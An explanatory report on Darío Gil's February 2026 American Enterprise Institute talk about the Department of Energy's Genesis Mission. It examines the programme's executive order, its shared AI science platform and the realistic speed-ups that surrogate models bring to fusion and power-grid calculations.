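# Darío Gil's February 2026 talk on the Genesis Mission at the American Enterprise Institute

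## The talk and the programme it described

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge of it. Its director is Darío Gil, an engineer who once led IBM's research division and is now DOE's Under Secretary for Science. In the last week of February 2026, Gil spoke at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, to seek support for the programme, which DOE had only begun to build.

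Almost everything known about the talk comes from one short news article, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), published on Friday 27 February. According to its opening line, Gil predicted that research can go a hundred times faster. A line under the headline refers to an "AI backbone" to connect technology firms, universities and DOE's laboratories. No event page, recording or transcript from AEI has been found. The date of the talk is uncertain because the body of the article gives it as Tuesday, which would be 24 February, while the photo caption gives it as Wednesday.

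### Why the Department of Energy, and why Gil

DOE's involvement in science goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The department grew in part out of that project and inherited research laboratories from it. Today it has 17 national laboratories, with about 40,000 scientists and engineers and several of the world's largest supercomputers. Some of the laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, but a great deal of their work is open science. Gil's office funds much of this research, in fusion, particle and nuclear physics, advanced computing, biology and environmental science. The office is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, according to the profile that accompanies *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (Gil, 2025).

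So the computers, data and scientists were already there. Gil made roughly this argument to Congress on 10 December 2025, testifying that decades of bipartisan funding had left DOE able to advance AI and apply it across its missions, and that the president's order built on AI work the department had already done (Department of Energy, 2025).

Gil came to the United States from Spain as an exchange student in the last year of high school, stayed, and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. He then spent 22 years at IBM Research, eventually becoming its director. In May 2016 his team put a quantum computer online for anyone to use, which he describes in his letter as the first of its kind. He was also behind the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, in which government, companies and universities pooled supercomputer time for research on the pandemic.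 The consortium was a small-scale precedent for the Genesis Mission, and it helps explain why Gil emphasises partnership with companies throughout his account of the programme.

Gil also had experience in Washington. He had sat on Trump's first council of science and technology advisers and then for five years on the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation. The board elected him chairman, the first from industry in 30 years. The Senate confirmed him to the DOE post on 18 September 2025, in a single 51–47 vote on a batch of nominees, according to *Baker Institute* (2025), an event page of the American Institute of Physics. Two months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked him to lead the new programme, according to the launch announcement carried by NETL, a national laboratory.

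### What the executive order set up

The Federal Register published Trump's order, number 14363, as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Its central instruction is to build the American Science and Security Platform ("the platform"), a system of computers, data, AI models and laboratory equipment for the whole programme to share. DOE is to train AI models for particular sciences on the federal government's scientific datasets. It is also to create AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as programs, databases or instruments. The agents are supposed to test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

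The Secretary of Energy is responsible for carrying this out within DOE, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership and brings in other agencies. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it includes no funding, and its provisions are subject to what Congress appropriates. One of the most important deadlines requires DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" a working platform.

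The order fixes its deadlines in days from signature. In calendar terms they come out as follows.

| Time allowed | Date | What DOE had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Submit a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the federal and industry computing, storage and networking available to the programme |
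| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from universities, companies and other agencies |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories have robotic facilities that AI could direct |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

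The list of challenges determines what the platform is for, because agencies that join the programme must use it for research on those challenges. DOE has to revise the list every year. Trump's order required the list to cover priority fields including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. DOE published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, more than the minimum of 20. According to a summary by the Association of American Universities (AAU), they range from securing the supply of critical minerals to delivering nuclear energy. Fusion and quantum computing, which Gil presented at AEI as the fields that would win over doubters, both fall within the order's priority fields.

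Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that around 15 federal agencies had joined the programme by its first anniversary and brought their own challenges. Wilkinson also counts the unveiling of the platform among the year's achievements. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's cohort at 297 projects. That is a lot of activity for one year, although the number of projects doesn't show how much faster any of them is going.

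### The official goal is a doubling

Before the AEI talk, the programme already had a numerical target, far below a hundredfold. DOE's launch announcement, published by Ames National Laboratory as *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution*, commits the programme to doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Gil repeated this doubling goal in the letter of 28 November 2025 and added that DOE's national laboratories would aim to reach it in half the time.

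The doubling goal came from DOE and dates from the programme's launch. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, ties it to Trump's signing of the order, but the order contains no such figure and promises only to "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery". Wilkinson made the opposite mistake a year later, listing the doubling among aims added since the launch.

Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, compounded. Doubling in five, as Gil wants the laboratories to do, requires about 15 per cent. These rates are harder to judge because Gil's letter gives no unit or starting level for "productivity and impact", and the order does not supply them either. DOE's annual report to the president has to cover the state of the platform, how far the laboratories have joined it, user training, partnerships, and results such as publications and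 prototypes. It does not have to include any ratio of scientific output to money or time, which is what productivity normally means.

Gil has since kept to the goal of doubling R&D productivity in a decade. It was the headline of Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) in June, and Zhang (2026) still gave it as the programme's aim in November, in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

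### A busy February

Gil spoke at AEI near the end of a month in which DOE was trying to set up the organisation to carry out the order. In December the department had already announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at the national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). On 9 February it launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and other outside partners take part (BriefGlance, *DOE Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*). The 26 challenges followed three days later. On 18 February university leaders and science philanthropists met DOE officials at a hotel outside Washington, where Gil was scheduled for 35 minutes of questions that morning (ORAU, 2026, agenda for the *DOE Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit*).

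The order's 90-day deadline for identifying computing resources fell on Sunday 22 February, two or three days before Gil spoke. Trump did not require DOE to publish the results, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the department had finished. This would be useful to know, because Gil relied heavily in his talk on the idea of using the technology companies' computers alongside the government's.

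On 23 February, within a day or two of the AEI event, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a group that works on technology and national security, posted a video interview with Gil. The caption describes Gil's programme as an initiative to double the productivity of American research.

### What Gil said, and what the reporter wrote

Broadband Breakfast's article mixes direct quotes from Gil, paraphrases attributed to him, and sentences with no stated source. The table separates the three, roughly in the article's order.

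| Subject | Content | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of research | A hundredfold acceleration is coming | Paraphrase credited to Gil |
| The shared system | An "AI backbone" will connect tech firms, research universities and the national laboratories | The line under the headline, with no credit to Gil |
| Connected science | It is now possible to imagine "an internet of science" | Gil, quoted |
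| What DOE is building | "the world's most complex and capable scientific instrument" | Gil, quoted |
| Simulation | The laboratories have some of the best simulation computing in the world | Paraphrase credited to Gil |
| Training AI on simulations | Language models trained on the results will make predictions and save time | Reporter, no source given |
| Automation | AI will carry out the whole scientific method, from hypothesis to analysis | Reporter, no source given |
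| Chains of research steps | AI can create "agentic workflows", which five years ago were "science fiction" | Gil, quoted |
| Computing power | The speed-up depends on access to the big technology companies' AI supercomputers | Reporter, no source given |
| Companies | DOE has partnered with Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia | Reporter, followed by a quoted phrase about mobilising the whole ecosystem |
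| Universities | They will help teach students to use AI in research | Paraphrase credited to Gil |
| Worries about AI risk | Results in fusion or quantum computing will bring detractors along | Paraphrase credited to Gil |
| Young scientists | Those "native to this way of thinking" will change the perspective | Gil, quoted, though the reporter supplied "this perspective" in brackets |
| China | The United States needs to move quickly | Paraphrase credited to Gil |
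| Pace | AI for science is "moving faster than people think", and the programme "has to scale" | Gil, quoted |

In the table, a simulation is a computer calculation of how a physical system behaves, based on the equations that describe it. An agentic workflow is a series of research steps that AI agents carry out or coordinate.

The quotations are reasonably consistent with Gil's other statements. In a letter three months before the talk, Gil had promised "the most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever built", nearly the phrase that Broadband Breakfast quotes. Gil was still talking about an "Internet of Science" when Zhang interviewed him in November 2026. Gil also habitually compares AI to an instrument. In June 2026 he told Nuwer (2026), in *Darío Gil*, that AI and quantum computers would do for very complex things what telescopes and microscopes did for the distant and the small.

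The hundredfold claim is much less well supported. It is the most striking claim in the article, but the article gives neither Gil's exact words nor a target date, a starting point, or any indication of what would go a hundred times faster. A single calculation could speed up that much while the project around it hardly moved. Neither the order nor Gil's letter contains the figure. The article is also a little careless elsewhere. It gives two different days for the event and refers to language models that DOE hopes to "trail", presumably meaning "train". Reporters seldom invent numbers, so Gil probably did say something about a factor of a hundred. Without a recording, though, what he was referring to is a guess, and it would be unfair to hold him to the broadest reading of a sentence that someone else wrote.

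The "AI backbone" is a milder case, because the order describes a shared platform in some detail and Gil's letter describes much the same thing. The closest phrase that is certainly Gil's own is "the internet of science".

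## The shared system Gil called an internet of science

The "AI backbone" in the news report is the American Science and Security Platform. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes it as including computers, data, experimental facilities and production capabilities, which could cover almost everything DOE owns. The part that engineers have documented, the American Science Cloud, is narrower. It is a set of online services that let a scientist, or an AI agent working for one, find data, use AI models and run jobs on computers at several laboratories.

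*Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (Li, Chunduru and colleagues, 2026) describes the cloud as a service layer on top of DOE's existing supercomputers and ESnet, the high-speed network between its laboratories. Congress funded the cloud before the Genesis Mission existed. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist outside the department, notes that the mission came four months after the $40 million in funding, and that DOE then adopted the cloud as the platform's infrastructure.

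### What the system joins together

In March 2026 the DOE Office of Science presented the design to its advisory committee in slides. They list 17 initial partners, including computing centres, data stores and research projects. Three of the partners run DOE's big open-science supercomputers: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Perlmutter at Berkeley. ESnet is also a partner. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, has its own teams working on the platform, which is one reason the platform is wider than the cloud.

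Most of the instruments join the system through a single partnership of DOE's large research facilities. In *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, a talk for particle physicists, Childers (2026) lists X-ray sources, the neutron source at Oak Ridge and accelerators at Fermilab, SLAC and elsewhere. More than 10,000 scientists use these facilities each year.

All of this depends on a common application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that a program can send to any participating site. The commands do things like check whether a machine is available, submit a job and handle files. Much of the other software is fairly ordinary. Globus, a file-transfer service that laboratories already use, moves the data, and the open-source program MLflow keeps track of AI models and their versions. A Model Access Gateway gives users one entry point to language models, including some from companies and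 some open models running on DOE machines.

Unlike the cloud, a supercomputer centre has its own machines, building, accounts and queue. The cloud leaves these in place. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* says the cloud "federates rather than centralizes", so that work can run near the data under common rules on identity.

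The name also suggests Amazon or Microsoft. Lockwood writes that the project has virtually nothing to do with commercial cloud providers and that DOE chose to invent its own cloud. DOE does run it, but Lockwood overstates the separation, since the March slides include commercial providers among the planned underlying resources. The larger difference for users is access. A commercial provider's customer pays and has a machine within minutes, while a user of DOE's cloud needs an approved project and may then have to queue.

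ESnet has carried data between laboratories since long before the Genesis Mission. A fast connection doesn't help a scientist who doesn't know that a dataset exists at another laboratory, or who has no account there. The cloud is supposed to solve those problems, using ESnet to carry the data.

Gil told the AEI audience that an internet of science could be imagined "for the first time ever". That gives the Genesis Mission too much credit. *Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* (2025) compares the American Science Cloud to the European Open Science Cloud, whose stated aim is a web of data and services for science. DOE also had an earlier programme to link its facilities, the Integrated Research Infrastructure, which is where the common API comes from. The hope that AI agents will do much of the linking is newer.

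### The layers of the cloud

The Office of Science divides the cloud into layers. A scientist would normally deal with only a few of them directly.

| Layer | Contents | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure resources | Supercomputing centres, laboratories, a new data facility, commercial cloud providers | The physical machines and storage |
| Infrastructure services | Software containers, storage interfaces, secure enclaves, data links | Letting the same program run on different machines, and walling off sensitive work |
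| Data services | Catalogue, curation, movement | Finding data, cleaning them and getting them to the right computer |
| Model services | Catalogue, fine-tuning, workflows | Finding an AI model and adapting it to a new problem |
| At-scale services | Training, inference, simulation | Running the large calculations |
| Agent framework | Reasoning models, orchestration, monitoring and control | Letting AI agents plan steps and start them at several sites |
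| Security and allocation | Authentication, access control, allocations, responsibility for risk | Deciding who may use what, and how much of it |

The data catalogue holds descriptions of datasets, while the data can stay at the laboratory that produced them. In *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)*, Bard (2026), the cloud's product manager, calls it a catalogue of catalogues, because most facilities already keep some list of their own. Bard distinguishes it from the "lakehouse", a store for cleaned-up data that programs can search directly.

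The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, is responsible for the AI models. Most of its teams make shared components rather than one large model of science. According to the Office of Science, they prepare data with AI, evaluate models, coordinate agents, work on safety and security, and develop models that reason across text, images and measurements. Other teams find data within DOE, set data standards, or draft agreements with companies.

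Separate teams then build models for fusion, the power grid, quantum magnets, X-ray and neutron images, and other subjects. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) describes the same split in funding from Congress, which went to the cloud, ModCon, pilot projects in data curation, and seed funding for teams in individual disciplines. A fusion team, for example, could use ModCon's tools to train and test a model, then put it in the cloud's catalogue for others to find.

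### One question at three laboratories

Suppose a materials scientist wants to know whether a new magnetic compound will stay magnetic at high temperature. Neutron measurements of similar compounds are at Oak Ridge, the simulation will run at Argonne, and the new sample has to go into an X-ray beam at SLAC. The example is invented, but its steps follow those Bard laid out in April 2026.

1. The scientist logs in once. The system issues a digital token, which determines what data and machines the scientist can reach at each site.
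2. The scientist searches the catalogue for measurements of similar compounds, or asks an agent to do it, and finds the set at Oak Ridge.
3. A second search turns up an AI model that can narrow down which versions of the compound deserve a full simulation.
4. The transfer service copies the Oak Ridge data to Argonne over ESnet.
5. The API submits the simulation. If the scientist has not named a site, software picks one. It can't split a single job between sites.
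6. SLAC measures the sample, registers the raw data in the catalogue and sends them to a computing site, where an AI model analyses them while the experiment is still going on.
7. The results go back to the scientist, or to an agent that chooses the next measurement. The system keeps a record of what ran where.

This could save scientists a lot of time even if calculations ran no faster, because they currently do much of the searching, copying and account-opening by hand. But the request can be delayed at several steps.

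The old neutron data may be unusable. American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* defines AI-ready data as clean, validated and machine-readable, with enough description to train a model. A file of numbers doesn't qualify if nobody recorded the temperature of the sample. Childers says the big research facilities have exabytes of high-quality data but only "multiple petabytes" of curated data. An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, so the curated share is probably well under one per cent, though some of the rest may not be worth curating.

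Permission is another obstacle. Each laboratory is responsible for the security of its own machines, and a shared login requires it to trust another institution to vet users. Bard attributes many of the difficulties with the shared login to policy and governance rather than technology.

Scheduling is another obstacle. Supercomputer centres schedule their machines for a small number of long jobs, whereas AI work that goes back and forth between sites needs many short ones. Li and colleagues found that the cloud offered reliable job scheduling at only some of DOE's leading centres. Time on an X-ray beam is scarcer still. Facilities usually award it months ahead based on written proposals, so a faster simulation at Argonne doesn't bring forward a slot at SLAC.

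Sensitive data may never get into the system. The cloud's developers plan secure enclaves, closed-off areas with their own access rules, for different levels of sensitivity. But laboratories often can't pool export-controlled measurements or companies' proprietary data, according to Li and colleagues. They propose federated learning, in which the model goes to each site, trains on the data there, and sends back only its changed parameters. In September 2026 this was still a proposal, and the cloud lacked several of the functions it would need. Access to classified material will probably take longer. The nuclear security administration is handling the security-related challenges through a separate funding process, and ordinary users of the cloud are unlikely to get access to its data soon.

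### A real run at Oak Ridge

*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the platform in use. It describes a 40-day experiment on how 360 pennycress plants coped with nickel in the soil. The researchers are insiders from Oak Ridge, which leads the cloud project, but they are frank about what is missing.

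A conveyor carried the plants past cameras day and night. Every hour, software sent the new images to Frontier, where an AI model picked out each plant and measured it. Biologists could type questions to an AI agent, which wrote and ran the code to answer them. On 3 May the system found that five plants had each lost more than 30 per cent of their leaf area within the day, and suggested checking the water. Technicians watered them, and by the next morning four had recovered. Under the old procedure, the biologists would have seen the problem only after the experiment ended.

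Questions about data Frontier had already processed took three to ten seconds to answer. Questions that required new processing took about five minutes for eight plants when the machine was free, and 30 minutes to two hours when it was busy. Processing one image takes about ten seconds, so nearly all of the long delay was queueing. The team avoided this wait by having Frontier do most of the work before anyone asked a question.

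The system replaced about 12 hours of manual analysis, cut analysis time by a factor of roughly 600, and extracted about a hundred times as many plant traits per run. The biologists expected a smaller gain in overall productivity, at least a doubling, and only in experiments where analysis is the bottleneck, because the plants still took 40 days to grow.

The run has a significant limitation as evidence for an internet of science because it connected two facilities, the greenhouse and Frontier, that are both at Oak Ridge. Rosendo and colleagues leave deployments across several national laboratories for future work. They also used existing software outside the platform to move the images and pass messages between agents, which they consider sensible because the platform would otherwise duplicate tools that already work.

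### An internet or an instrument?

Gil's comparisons to the internet and to a big scientific instrument suggest rather different systems. The internet has no single owner and more or less anyone can join, while a big scientific instrument has an operator and usually a committee that decides who can use it.

Gil's comparison to the internet fits the way engineers are connecting the laboratories. Each laboratory keeps its own computers, queues and security rules, but agrees to support common commands. To add a new source of data, a laboratory registers it in the catalogue and accepts the shared login. Bard calls the cloud a fabric for others to build on, and users are supposed to be able to add their own tools.

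"Internet of science" is a poor description of who can use the system. In May 2026, Childers reported, only people at DOE laboratories could log in. The later rules in American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* admit only teams that hold a Phase I award from the Genesis Mission and have approval to use the Model Access Gateway. Phase I awards are small grants of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work. According to American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*, after a team wins an award, its leader applies to set up a project, and the other members ask the leader for permission to join. Computing time and other resources belong to the project, not to individual members.

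Scientists at universities and companies can use the shared system, but they need an award, much as astronomers have to apply for telescope time. The Department of Energy (DOE) says it will open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies". In March 2026 a group of experts from across DOE was still working out how to vet users.

Gil may never have meant "open" when he compared the system to the internet, so it would be unfair to hold him too strictly to that image. In June, Nextgov reported, he used the phrase "an internet of science" for AI agents that connect powerful classical computers with future quantum ones, which is a point about machines rather than people. The internet's history also supports his comparison, because it grew out of ARPANET, a Pentagon-funded network whose early users were mostly the Pentagon's own research contractors. The platform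 looks much more like ARPANET than today's internet, and it could open up in the same way if DOE wanted it to.

### What was running, from February to November 2026

When Gil spoke at AEI, very little of this was available to use. Developers had begun work on the cloud on 1 October 2025 and had 12 months to produce a minimum viable product, meaning a first version with just enough in it to be useful. The plan allowed three months for a shared login across several computing centres, six for two or three research teams to run complete projects, and nine for an early system of agents. The developers had scheduled the first demonstrations for the end of March, a month after the talk. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that Gil, speaking at Brookhaven National Laboratory on 6 February, stressed the need for more data and more computing power.

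The computing power was to come from new machines built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. DOE had bought its existing supercomputers mainly for high-precision simulation, and Gil wanted AI machines to go with them.

| Machine | Laboratory | Design | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000 AMD GPUs | Running |
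| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia GPUs | Due in 2026, apparently not yet open |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | Announced |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD processors, for simulation and AI together | Delivery expected in 2028 |

The figures for Equinox and Solstice come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, and the date for Discovery comes from StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. Solstice would have by far the most GPUs of the four, but its plans are the vaguest, and Lockwood could not establish who was paying for it or where it would be located.

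Lux was the first to arrive. On 16 November 2026 it entered the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The ranking uses high-precision arithmetic, so it probably understates the performance of a machine meant for AI. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that the first Genesis Mission supercomputer was live, which implies that Equinox was not. So for almost all of the programme's first year, its computing came from machines that DOE already had or could borrow.

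The software came sooner. By May, Childers could list a working login for DOE laboratories, a central register of data, access to language models, and remote submission of jobs to the three main computing centres. On 22 July, DOE first showed the platform publicly, at a summit in a Washington hotel. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience applauded, although some were a little disappointed that the demonstration was a recorded video. The video focused on the single login and the Model Access Gateway. DOE also announced at the summit that 278 teams from 342 institutions would get access.

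The shared login had been the cloud's three-month milestone, and in July, more than nine months into the project, it was still the most prominent achievement. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge, who directs the cloud project, told FedScoop that the login had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, much as Bard had suggested in April.

DOE very probably met the order's 21 August deadline for a first demonstration on one of its challenges, partly because the order required it only to "seek" to give one. The summit took place 30 days before the deadline. A recorded video is weak evidence of a working system, but the plant experiment is much better. It was relevant to critical minerals and ran in the spring on parts of the platform that were in real use, and DOE counts the project behind it among those already working on the national challenges. The experiment would arguably satisfy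 even the stricter version of the deadline in the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*, which omits the word "seek".

Data remain the largest unfinished part of the system. In September, Rosendo and colleagues wrote that the lakehouse was still in progress and that other projects could not yet adopt it on the same terms as their own. In November, Gil told Wilkinson that "a huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets AI-ready. Computing power is easier to add because DOE can order a machine like Lux from a manufacturer. Cleaning up old measurements requires people who understand how each experiment worked, and some of them have retired.

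## Training AI models on the results of simulations

Simulations avoid much of the trouble with old measurements because a researcher has to enter every setting before a run, which leaves a full record of the conditions behind the results. A laboratory can also generate more data when it needs to, if it has the computer time. According to Broadband Breakfast, DOE hopes to train "large language models" on such data.

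That phrase is the reporter's. When Gil described the idea to Nuwer in June 2026, he spoke of "AI-driven surrogate models" trained on validated simulations. A surrogate model learns from many finished simulations to predict the result of a new one without running it. Gil very probably meant the same thing at AEI.

### How a surrogate model learns

Fusion is one of Gil's favourite examples. In many fusion experiments, magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Turbulence in the plasma carries heat towards the walls. Designers want to know how much heat a new reactor would lose this way. Physicists can calculate it from the equations of motion of the charged particles, but one simulation can take hundreds of hours on a GPU, according to *A Pre-trained Variational Autoencoder for Gyrokinetic Plasma Turbulence Surrogate Modeling* (Yang, Nicholson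 and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge and two universities.

The team building a surrogate first chooses which cases to simulate. If six settings matter, trying every combination of ten values for each would take a million runs, so the team picks perhaps a few hundred combinations, spread over the range that a real reactor might use. It can also choose cases as it goes along. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the company General Atomics did this for *TGLF-WINN* (2025), a fusion surrogate, by adding training cases where the model was most uncertain.

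Next the team runs the simulations, which usually takes the most computing time. It sets aside some of the results, say a tenth, and trains a neural network on the rest. The network estimates each result from the simulation's inputs, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. This repeats many thousands of times.

A model trained to minimize the average error over every point of an image tends to produce a blurred picture of turbulence, with the small eddies smoothed away. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for getting the strength of the fluctuations wrong at each scale, from large eddies to small ones.

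The team then tests the model on the cases held out of training. Those cases need to be separate from the training data, because two snapshots taken a moment apart in the same run are nearly identical, and a model trained on one will look very good when tested on the other. Even a fair test mostly shows that the model can predict cases that fall between those it trained on.

If the model passes, the designer can use it for new cases and get answers in seconds. The team still needs a rule for when to go back to the full simulation. A common method is to train several copies of the network from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Where the predictions disagree, the team runs the simulation and adds the result to the training data.

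### Surrogates, foundation models and language models

DOE is interested in at least three kinds of AI model, and they would do different jobs in the fusion example.

| Kind of model | What it learns from | What it produces | Job in the fusion example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Mostly text and code, often images too | Text and code | Search the literature, write input files, start runs, explain results |
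| Surrogate model | Simulations of one kind of system | Numbers, or maps of a quantity such as temperature | Predict the heat loss of a new design |
| Scientific foundation model | Large and varied collections of scientific data | Predictions for several kinds of system, usually after some extra training | Give the team a head start when it can afford only a few simulations |

Broadband Breakfast describes making predictions from simulation data. This work calls for a surrogate, or for a foundation model adapted to act as one. A language model is poorly suited to it because the temperatures at a million points in a plasma make a very long piece of text, and a network designed for grids of numbers can process them with much less computation.

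Language models are useful for tasks around the calculation. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report on what DOE should do with such models, suggests using them to describe simulation results in words and to choose, case by case, between a conventional solver and a trained predictor. The reporter may have combined two separate plans. Larson (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, an account of a podcast interview with Gil for the trade magazine POWER, says the new supercomputers will both train surrogates and adapt the technology companies' leading models to science.

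Foundation models are attractive mainly because simulations take so much computing. The National Academies found that a model trained on a broad range of physics and then adapted to a new system often does better than one trained only on that system. Yang and colleagues had only about 1,000 snapshots from the full plasma simulations, so they started with the part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, that compresses pictures. It had been trained on ordinary pictures rather than physics data, but what it had learned about edges and textures also helped with eddies. A second network then learned how the compressed pictures change from one moment to the next.

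DOE is also paying for broader models. Zhang reported that DOE's December 2025 awards included $30 million to Argonne for the models consortium, ModCon. It is unclear how large such models need to be. In AISSAI's *Foundation Models for Science*, a summary of a panel discussion among researchers, Gregor Kasieczka said existing models were probably too small to reach the most interesting regime.

### How much a surrogate saves

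In Larson's paraphrase, Gil said that fusion surrogates make predictions thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the simulations they were trained on. This figure appears to apply to a single prediction after training. The speedup for a whole study can be much smaller, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose one simulation takes 1,000 node-hours, where a node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. A team needs 500 simulations to train an AI model, which take 500,000 node-hours, and the training itself takes another 10,000. Each prediction then takes 0.1 node-hours, 10,000 times less than a simulation, but the team has used 510,000 node-hours before making the first one. For N predictions, running a simulation each time would take 1,000N ÷ (510,000 + 0.1N) times as many node-hours as training and using the model.

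| Predictions | Node-hours with full simulations | Node-hours with the surrogate, training included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 510,010 | The surrogate costs five times as much |
| 510 | 510,000 | 510,051 | Roughly break-even |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 511,000 | About 20-fold saving |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 520,000 | About 190-fold saving |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 610,000 | About 1,600-fold saving |

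Training a surrogate is well worth the effort for a team with a million questions, but not for one with a few hundred.

The table leaves out the cases that go back to the full simulation, which greatly reduce the saving. If the team sends back 1 per cent of its 100,000 cases, they add a million node-hours and cut the saving from about 190-fold to 66-fold. At 5 per cent, the saving is 18-fold. To save a hundredfold, the team would have to send back fewer than one case in 200. Making more predictions would hardly help, because a return rate of 1 per cent keeps the saving below a hundredfold however many there are.

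The comparison is also slightly unrealistic. Running 100,000 full simulations would occupy a machine with 10,000 nodes for nearly 14 months, and no laboratory would give one team that much time. Without the surrogate, the team would have simulated a few hundred designs and picked the best. The surrogate lets it search far more widely, but how much that helps depends on whether there are better designs to find.

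### Measured speed-ups for the grid and for fusion

IBM Research developed GENCO, a neural solver for power grids, with the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec and research partners including Brookhaven National Laboratory. GENCO's main task is power flow, which means calculating the voltage at every junction of a grid and the power through every line. Operators have to repeat this calculation for every line or transformer that might fail. One large operator checks about 10,000 such cases every few minutes, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*.

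Engineers already have two ways to calculate power flow. The full alternating-current (AC) calculation is accurate but slow. A simplified "direct-current" (DC) version is fast but leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) report in *GENCO* power-flow solutions up to 30 times faster than Newton–Raphson, the standard AC method. They also report up to 81 times the speed of a conventional solver on the harder problem of finding the cheapest way to run the generators. Brookhaven Lab puts this second figure at 85, with costs within 0.3 per cent of the best solution.

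GENCO is 30 times faster than a full AC calculation, but it is less accurate. Its errors in balancing active power are about as large as those of the DC approximation, and it takes twice as long to run as that approximation. However, it also gives engineers the voltages and reactive power that the DC approximation omits. This combination of speed, accuracy and detail is good for screening thousands of cases.

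Puech and colleagues also criticize how their field measures speed. They point out that many published comparisons run a neural solver on a GPU and a conventional one on a single processor core. The hardware alone can account for much of the difference. T&D World's *envelio Aims to Accelerate Simulation, Reduce Grid Interconnection Backlog through 'Physics-First' Software* reports a vendor's claim that its GPU-based power-flow solver is up to 20,000 times faster than desktop tools. Even if the vendor is exaggerating, a large speed-up over old software is weak evidence of what AI contributes.

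Gil has a more ambitious figure for the grid. Larson reports that Brookhaven is building an emulator, Grid FM, to speed up power-flow calculations by a factor of 100. Gil's example was a study of the Texas grid with more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 possible failures and ten daily patterns of demand in five-minute steps. The study would require roughly 10 billion calculations, taking 20 years by conventional methods and two months with Grid FM. The arithmetic is correct, but the study would take eight months with GENCO, the Grid FM project's first published solver, at its best measured speed for power flow. Gil may have had a later version or a slower baseline in mind. Cutting the time from 20 years to eight months would still make the study feasible.

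In fusion, the speed-ups are larger and harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues' surrogate generates thousands of time steps in seconds on one GPU, while a full simulation can take hundreds of GPU-hours. The ratio of around a hundred thousand is misleading because the full simulation follows the plasma particles in five dimensions, while the surrogate produces two-dimensional pictures of four quantities. For a simpler test system, the team also shrank the training pictures from 512 by 512 points to 64 by 64. The surrogate did reproduce how density and electric potential fluctuate together, which largely determines how fast particles escape.

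*TGLF-WINN* makes a smaller claim, and its comparison is easier to trust. Its model was 45 times faster than TGLF, with comparable accuracy, when researchers used both to reconstruct conditions in a plasma. Physicists use TGLF, a simplified model, because full simulations are too slow, so the 45-fold speedup is on top of the one TGLF already provides.

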